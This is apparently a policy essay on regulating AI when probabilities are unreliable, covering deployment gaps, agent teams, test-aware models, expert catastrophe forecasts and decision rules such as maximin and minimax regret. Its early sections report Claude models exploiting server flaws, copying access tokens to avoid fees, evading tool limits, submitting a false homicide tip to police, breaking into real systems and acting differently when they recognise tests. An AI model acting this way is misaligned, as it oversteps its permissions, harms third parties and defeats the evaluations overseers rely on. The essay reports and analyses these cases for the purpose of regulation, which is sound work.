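Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a deployed system usually contains much more than the model that testers examined. It includes data sources, other software and people who act on its output, and any of these can fail or change. Users also adapt to the system and find new uses for it. For example, OpenAI says in its account of GPT-4o that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

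Even a modest change in who is asking can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose the medicines chatbot gives dangerous advice on 0.1% of complete questions and 5% of questions that leave out something important, such as the patient's age. If 2% of the test questions are incomplete, the measured failure rate is about 0.2%. If 40% of patients' questions are incomplete, the rate in use is about 2.1%, or about ten times as high. Testers who know the real proportions can correct for this, but only if they included some incomplete questions in the test.

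Testing a system without the full range of its users can also make it look more dangerous than it is, for instance when testers ask mostly hard or hostile questions and the public asks mostly easy ones. Testing it without the tools it will have in use usually makes it look safer, because a model that can only write text has fewer ways to do harm than one that can browse, run programs and fill in forms.

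Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude: running commands on a server through a flaw in its software, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

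The incident that drew most attention involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that was told to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes much of Anthropic's account. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18 it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

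Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in early October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that they had never received it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server. It found a script there that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and then used a flaw in that code to run commands. While helping a researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 avoided a state agency's fee for database access by running its queries with a token that it had copied from the agency's public dashboard. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence",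 meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

These were evaluations and internal projects, so they do not show how often customers' copies of Claude do such things, but they illustrate how a closed test could miss the problem. If the testers had used a saved copy of the police page, Claude could have filled in the same form without anyone receiving it, and a grader might have marked the task as complete. More runs on saved pages would have produced more completed tasks. The live test exposed the behaviour, but it also resulted in a false tip being sent to the police.

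Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases when it tested them. This result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next one may look different.

### Changes made after the test

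A test result applies to the version tested. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it concluded from the April episode that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. An update may make the system safer or more dangerous, and further tests of the old version cannot show which. Testing each change separately is also not enough, because OpenAI's changes looked good until it combined them.

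A system can change even if nobody retrains it. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. A model that failed a dangerous task with an hour of computing might succeed with a week of it. The original test would then make the model look safer than it would be in use, and repeating the test with the same amount of computing would be just as misleading.

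### Agents that work in teams

Developers usually test one agent at a time, but companies have begun to split large jobs among several. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 other synthetic patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

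No program could meet both goals. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 or more. The budget allows for treating only 14, which is half of the patients with sepsis. The researchers deliberately made the goals incompatible to see which one the agents would favour.

A single agent wrote the whole program. In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. In another task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of them misinformation, and had to trade accuracy against page views. Each model ran about 30 times in each arrangement. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than single agents on the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommendations that were not misinformation.

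| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap between single-agent and team results on one task and the smallest on the other. A regulator therefore can't estimate a model's team result by subtracting a standard amount from its single-agent result. A model's gap on one task would not help much in predicting its gap on another.

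Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. After they adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was about four points.

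This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because they assigned agents to teams at random but could only observe which agents ran the program and which fixed it. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to back each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

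Some obvious remedies, such as a group chat and having agents review one another's work, did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought most teams' safety close to or above that of single agents. Two teams built from the same model can therefore differ greatly in safety, so a regulator would need results for the arrangement the company plans to use.

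The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with ethically dubious requests. Teams of Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps, and the other models showed smaller ones.

The study does not show how common such gaps are, because all of the models came from one company and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap. A team that keeps to the budget has also followed one of its instructions, and someone could defend that choice. But anyone who had tested only a single agent would have been wrong about the team's choice, and another thousand runs of that agent would not have corrected the mistake.

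### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model could behave this way without being designed to.

A model's ability to recognise tests limits how much a clean result can prove. Suppose an unsafe model has a probability r of recognising a test, and behaves well throughout if it does. Its probability of passing is then at least r, however many questions the test contains. If a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio of a pass (unsafe to safe) cannot fall below r. With r at 30%, a regulator who starts from even odds would still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 23% after an unlimited number of clean answers. Only a test that the model is less likely to recognise would lower that figure.

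Tests can also make a model look more harmful than it would be in use, because a model that thinks nothing real is at stake may do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic faced this difficulty in a September 2026 assessment of four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic could not tell how they would have behaved if they had believed the systems were real. In the original incident, Claude Mythos 5 had stated that the real internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not. A model's statement that it is being tested therefore does not establish whether it would behave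 the same way in real use.

### When tests have predicted behaviour in use

Testing before release can still be useful. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues, for example, mostly tracked the rates OpenAI later observed. The researchers replayed real conversations, which removed much of the difference between users in testing and users after release, and they looked for kinds of misbehaviour that were already defined.

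Less formal tests have also given some warning. OpenAI's staff sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update but could not say exactly what. Anthropic's earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of the behaviour behind its hacking incidents. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, had searched for users' login details during a task. But Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning that the behaviour could be so severe.

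After the incidents, Anthropic wrote tests aimed at the behaviours involved, and Mythos 5 stood out as the worst. In one test it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the two newer models. This suggests that the right test could have shown Mythos 5 to be unusually risky before the incidents, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast because Anthropic already knew what to look for. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

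A regulator can ask a developer what it predicted before earlier releases and what happened afterwards. If the predictions were usually within a factor of three of the actual outcome, the regulator has some basis for a margin of error on the next one. That record would be much less useful for a company that has only sold a chatbot and now wants to release a team of agents with access to the web.

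## Can expert estimates supply the missing probabilities?

A developer's record of past predictions is little help with a harm that has never happened, so people often ask experts to estimate its probability. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that "P(doom)", someone's personal probability that AI will end in disaster, has suddenly become a mainstream term. Harford cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. A regulator who reads this estimate needs to know how Hubinger arrived at it.

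A probability can come from observed frequencies, a causal model or someone's judgement. A regulator could use any of these for the medicines chatbot's ordinary errors. Pharmacists could check 10,000 answers and find 30 wrong doses. If an engineer knows that the chatbot misreads one handwritten prescription in 50, and that 10% of patients upload one, they could calculate that this fault affects one patient in 500. A pharmacist with no data could guess, and a month of use would show how good the guess was.

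A causal model can sometimes provide a probability for a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroids. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of very large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count and no comparable model, so estimates rest on judgement that nobody can check in time.

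### The case against using the estimates

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that a government that restricts people, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, has to give reasons that those people could reasonably accept, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't owe anyone an explanation. So if a government relies on a risk estimate, someone must be able to justify it to a sceptic.

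Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases can't justify these estimates because none are similar enough. Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the prediction by 20%. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory does not help much either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even if they were right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control such an AI.

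Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the probability of very rare events. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

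Those totals are so large because the two forecasters are scored on different events, nearly all of which have probabilities above 1%, where the forecasters agree. On the order of 100,000 events are enough under either rule if both forecast the same events, and about 1,000 are enough if all the events have a true probability below 1%. Exaggerated probabilities for rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But their objection about the lack of similar cases still stands, because a forecaster who does well on 1,000 rare floods and bankruptcies has shown no skill at predicting extinction by AI.

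They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. Exaggerating the probability from 0.01% to 1% and then multiplying it by billions of lives could make it seem worth stopping AI development altogether.

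Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. However, they leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions must prove their case. This view about the burden of proof is not evidence that the risk is low. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a prediction about something that has never happened.

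### Splitting the catastrophe into parts

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson disputes the claim that history offers no guide. He divides extinction by AI into three events: someone develops an AI far more capable than people, it does not share human goals, and it displaces humanity. Each has precedents. AI already beats people at chess and many other tasks. Some AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it all. Humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable species to extinction. An expert can estimate a probability for each event and multiply the three.

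Tokson adds that regulators have long acted on rough estimates in areas such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, while conceding that the uncertainty about AI is greater. If regulators had to wait for precise figures, they could hardly ever act against a new catastrophic risk. This seems right, but it supports acting without a reliable probability, for which Tokson recommends maximin. It does not make the estimated probability more reliable.

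Multiplying the parts also multiplies their errors. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be from 0.1% to 73%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so three estimates that are each typically wrong by a factor of three give a product that is typically wrong by a factor of about seven. But someone who is too pessimistic about one part may be too pessimistic about all of them, and if each estimate is too high by a factor of three, the product is too high by a factor of 27.

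The events may also be connected. Suppose an expert looks at each history separately and gives each of the three events a probability of 10%, for a product of 0.1%. If a highly capable AI would be much harder to control than today's systems, the two later probabilities might each be 50% once such an AI exists, and the product would be 2.5%, or 25 times as high. The product could also be lower, because early accidents might lead governments to impose safeguards. The expert needs the probability of each event given the ones before it, and the histories of chess programs and invasive species provide little evidence about that. Tokson's method is still useful for identifying the step on which two experts disagree.

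The method of combining estimates also matters when uncertainty is wide. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the component probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But if nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 5.1%. A regulator who gives the ten experts equal weight and wants to minimise expected deaths should use the average, so a lower figure is not automatically the right one for policy.

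### How experts and forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on these questions from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

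Narayanan and Kapoor report median estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts disagreed with one another by more than the gap between these medians. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Months of discussion did little to narrow these differences, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. More discussion of AI would probably not have settled those differences.

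Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate progress in general.

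Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone using the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' figures. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends, though taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. A regulator therefore can't choose between 3% and 0.38% by asking who has predicted better so far.

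Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel also seems to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and also found underestimation, with superforecasters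 further off than AI experts. Faster progress makes forecasts that assumed slow progress less useful, though it does not necessarily mean more danger.

The table shows the panel's median forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They come from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The second also reports how four leading AI models answered a similar question in September.

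| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters, usually specialised systems, now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. But researchers don't yet know how well this success carries over to very unusual questions, such as those about extinction.

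Forecasters agree much more about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters can compare such an event with past cyberattacks and infrastructure failures.

### Keeping the uncertainty visible

A regulator who uses these estimates should at least avoid reducing them to one number. A median of 3% hides the spread between 0.25% and 12%, and a range for the group doesn't show how unsure each member was. Reports should therefore give both the group's range and each member's uncertainty, along with the exact wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded a result in *Introducing LEAP* after critics noticed that the question had asked panelists to predict a later judgement by other people, not the event itself.

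Forecasters can also state how much confidence the evidence deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who judge this partly by how sound the evidence is and how widely reasonable opinions differ. A regulator might then read "0.3%, high confidence (10,000 answers checked)" for the chatbot's error rate, and "0.1% to 10%, low confidence (no similar cases, experts disagree)" for the chance of a catastrophe.

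Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to attach numbers to scenarios of unimagined harms. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. An agency then combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and commissions another story.

Carpenter and colleagues take the idea from a US terrorism-insurance programme that required insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb at a particular junction in Atlanta spread radioactive caesium over the city. No such attack has ever happened. Underwriters would have a harder job under the new proposal because they would also have to estimate a probability, whereas the terrorism programme mainly required estimates of losses.

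In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss from a type of catastrophe is λξ, where λ is how often it happens per year and ξ is the average loss. An analyst who thinks of only a share π of the scenarios underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ. For example, a type of disaster that causes $50 billion in losses once every 1,000 years has an expected loss of $50 million a year. An analyst who thinks of only a fifth of the scenarios underestimates that by $40 million.

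Separating the two jobs keeps the person who wrote a frightening story from also deciding how likely it is, and underwriters can put the probability close to zero. But Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is true of forecasts of AI risk. Underwriters normally correct their mistakes when claims arrive, but here there are no claims to learn from. One disaster may also trigger another, as when a power failure disrupts financial markets, although Carpenter and colleagues think their model could allow for this.

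The scenarios may be more useful than the probability estimates. In one, a terrorist asks an AI for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory to produce it and releases it on the New York subway. Security agencies could watch for such requests or check the laboratory's supplies without an accurate estimate of how likely the attack is.

### What a rough estimate can still do

Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can settle some decisions. Suppose breakeven analysis shows that a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the yearly chance of an accident is above 0.02%. An estimate of 1% then justifies the safeguard even if it is ten times too high, while an estimate of 0.03% leaves the question open. For extinction by AI, even the order of magnitude is disputed. The forecasts of smaller disasters are better supported, and a chance of 62% or 70% by 2050 would justify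 inexpensive preparations such as incident reporting even if the true figure were 10%.

Comparisons between expert estimates may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. Experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If they exaggerate both probabilities by the same factor, the ratio is still correct, and it gives a regulator a reason to track how fast AI is improving.

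Written probabilities also make it possible to find out who was wrong, as a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. This applies mainly to questions whose answers will be known within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting clearly defined AI milestones. A regulator could use such forecasts to plan when to review its rules. But because AI progress has usually come sooner than forecasters expected, starting the review when AI reaches the milestone would be safer than waiting for the predicted date.

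## Which decision rule can a regulator use without reliable probabilities?

Suppose the health regulator has read the test results and the experts' forecasts and still cannot say how likely the medicines chatbot is to be dangerous, but has to decide anyway. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and two officials who agree on every fact can reach different decisions if they follow different rules.

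To compare the rules, assume that the chatbot is either safe or dangerous. The regulator can refuse it, release it in stages (starting with a few clinics and stopping if patients come to harm), or release it to everyone. The table gives the value of each outcome. These values are assumed, not estimated, and each unit could stand for a million dollars' worth of health gained or lost.

| Option | If safe | If dangerous |
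|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Staged release | 40 | −30 |
| Open release | 100 | −400 |

### Rules that use no evidence about probability

Theorists agree that the first step is to discard any option that is dominated, meaning that some other option is never worse and sometimes better. For example, open release without any way for patients to report mistakes might be worth 100 if the chatbot is safe and −500 if it is dangerous. Ordinary open release dominates it. None of the three options in the table dominates another, because open release is best if the chatbot is safe, refusal is best if it is dangerous, and staged release comes second in both cases.

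Choosing among the remaining options is harder. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) says there is no single optimal way to do it, only reasonable ways. It quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, the regulator compares only the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes are 0 for refusal, −30 for staged release and −400 for open release, so the regulator refuses the chatbot. It would still refuse if staged release were worth 40 million when the chatbot is safe and lost only 1 when it is dangerous.

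Under the principle of insufficient reason, a regulator with no grounds for thinking one possibility more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. The regulator then averages each row of the table, which gives 0 for refusal, (40 − 30)/2 = 5 for staged release, and (100 − 400)/2 = −150 for open release. Staged release has the highest average, so the regulator chooses it.

Leonard Savage thought maximin too pessimistic and suggested comparing each outcome with the best one available in the same circumstances. The shortfall is called regret. If the chatbot is safe, the best result is 100, so refusing it means a regret of 100. If the chatbot is dangerous, the best result is 0, so releasing it openly means a regret of 400. Under minimax regret, the regulator picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

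| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Staged release | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Open release | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Under minimax regret, the regulator again chooses staged release. People sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), but the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. A regulator following maximin ignores how much good a refused product would have done, while one following minimax regret counts that loss as much as a harm of the same size.

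Sinn (1980) lists one more classical rule, the optimism-pessimism index of the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The regulator gives the best outcome of each option a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives the worst outcome the rest. Refusal is always worth 0. The other two options are worth

staged release: 40w − 30(1 − w) = 70w − 30

open release: 100w − 400(1 − w) = 500w − 400.

Staged release ranks above refusal when w is greater than 3/7 (about 0.43), and open release ranks above staged release when w is greater than 37/43 (about 0.86). A weight of 0 gives the same choice as maximin, and a weight of 1 gives "maximax", the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. The weight measures the regulator's optimism, so testing the chatbot could not show that the weight is wrong.

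### How much probability the decision needs

In breakeven analysis, the regulator calculates how likely danger must be to change the decision. If p is the probability that the chatbot is dangerous, the expected values are 0 for refusal, 40 − 70p for staged release and 100 − 500p for open release. Staged release beats refusal if p is below 40/70, or about 57%. Open release beats staged release if p is below 60/430, or about 14%. So the regulator should release the chatbot openly if the probability of danger is below 14%, release it in stages between 14% and 57%, and refuse it above 57%.

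The same formula works for any choice between a cautious option and a bolder one. Dominitz and Manski (2026) give it in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* for a doctor choosing between keeping a patient under observation and treating them aggressively. The threshold is G/(G + L), where G is how much better the bolder option does than the cautious one if things go well, and L is how much worse it does if they go badly. Open release does 60 better than staged release if the chatbot is safe and 370 worse if it is dangerous, so the threshold is 60/430.

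These thresholds are one minus those for the Hurwicz rule (1 − 3/7 = 4/7). With only two possibilities, the weight on the best outcome is used in the calculation exactly as a probability of safety would be, but unlike the weight, a probability can be challenged with evidence.

A regulator may therefore need to know only which side of a threshold the probability is on. Officials whose estimates of the chance of danger range from 20% to 50% should all choose staged release. Another month of testing that narrowed the range to between 30% and 40% would not change the decision. A smaller disagreement, between 12% and 16%, would matter because the threshold for open release lies between those figures.

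If the range includes a threshold, the regulator still needs one of the other rules. Suppose the probability of danger is between 40% and 70%, which leaves a choice between refusal and staged release. Refusal could be worse by up to 12 (at 40%) and staged release by up to 9 (at 70%), so minimax regret favours staged release. Dominitz and Manski show that with two such options, minimax regret amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range, here 55%, with the threshold of 57%. An official who applies maximin to the expected values considers only the 70% end, where staged release is worth −9 and refusal 0, and therefore refuses.

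The thresholds depend on the payoffs, which include value judgements. If the harm from open release of a dangerous chatbot were 4,000 instead of 400, the threshold for open release would fall from 14% to about 1.5%. At 40,000, it would be about 0.15%. Sceptical forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and concerned forecasters put it at 20%. Estimates that far apart would fall on opposite sides of the 0.15% threshold. Breakeven analysis is therefore most useful for moderate harms and becomes less useful as the worst case grows.

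Sunstein recommends it when the uncertainty is bounded. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation should go ahead because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost. But if a new technology might do nothing or might end the human race, and its benefits are equally unclear, he sees no threshold that a regulator could use.

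### The case for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, is sometimes reasonable. In his example, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, another will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. Most people would take the second option. Sunstein, who quotes the example, notes that known probabilities could reverse the answer, for instance if the first option paid $100 in all but one case in ten million.

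Gardiner builds on John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Rawls did not think maximin suited most decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it rational under three conditions:

- The chooser has no basis, or a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
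- The maximin choice is acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more than it guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Gardiner turned this into a principle that regulators should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. He added that the worst case must be realistic, so that nobody can stop a project by inventing a disaster. He thought climate change met the conditions because its harms are uncertain and may be catastrophic, while the cost of limiting emissions is manageable in comparison. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues in response that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

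Tokson recommends maximin for AI and points out that most experts in the field consider the danger of a catastrophe substantial. Tokson concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving developers alone or waiting to see what happens. One example Tokson gives is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

That conclusion is milder than maximin, which favours regulation over no regulation but would favour a ban if one were available and had a better worst outcome. Tokson also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it blocked outweighed the harms, a comparison that maximin leaves out. Tokson's policy is closer to the staged release that the regulator would choose under minimax regret.

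Rawls's conditions do not clearly support refusing the chatbot either. A loss of 400 may be unacceptable, which is a good reason to reject open release. But the health system may be able to tolerate a loss of 30, and refusing would give up a possible gain of 40 that patients would care about. Applied this way, the conditions rule out open release but do not settle the choice between refusal and staged release.

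Economists objected that maximin makes sense only for people with an extreme fear of risk. In an example that Rawls used, one option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, someone following maximin gives up a chance at 1,000 to be sure of at least a thousandth. This is absurd when the payoffs are dollars, but sensible if the chooser will die without that thousandth. Rawls's defenders say that choosing a society's basic principles is more like the second case. They also compare using maximin there to buying insurance, which people do without being unusually timid.

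Rawls later gave the absence of probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two conditions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the related view that dislike of risk justifies precaution better than dislike of unknown probabilities does. If this is right, learning that a catastrophe has a 2% chance would not by itself remove the case for precaution. A regulator would still have to consider how bad the catastrophe would be and what avoiding it would cost.

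### What precaution can cost

Sunstein's main objection to maximin is that avoiding the worst case can be very expensive and can mean giving up large benefits. These include what he calls "miracles", extraordinary gains whose probability may be as uncertain as that of a catastrophe. In *Maximin* (2020), he writes that the rule is, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to make people worse off. If we eliminated the worst cases associated with AI, he says, we would lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

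He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many serious but lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, the society spends whatever it takes to eliminate the possible catastrophes. Eliminating even one might leave it no money to deal with the lesser hazards that are very likely to happen.

Precautions can also create uncertain dangers of their own. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of a country that avoids nuclear power for fear of an accident and burns more coal instead, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Strict testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. Similarly, patients who cannot use the medicines chatbot might ask an unapproved one.

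Sunstein thinks people overlook these dangers because they dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so the harm from a new product looks worse to them than the harm from not having it. If the regulator instead counts every missed benefit as a loss, refusing a safe chatbot is worth −100 and releasing it in stages −60. The worst outcomes are then −100 for refusal, −60 for staged release and −400 for open release, so maximin favours staged release. These are the figures from the regret table with the signs reversed, so much of the dispute between maximin and minimax regret is about whether to count a missed benefit as a harm.

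Sunstein thinks maximin is sometimes reasonable. He suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose allowing a new technology would gain $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin favours a ban, but a country that can easily absorb $10 million has little reason to impose one. The rule is much more attractive when the best cases are similar and the difference between the worst cases is a matter of life and death. Officials can often make these comparisons without probabilities if they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

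Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He therefore disagrees with Tokson less than the phrase "terrible idea" suggests. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the benefits that a precaution would block.

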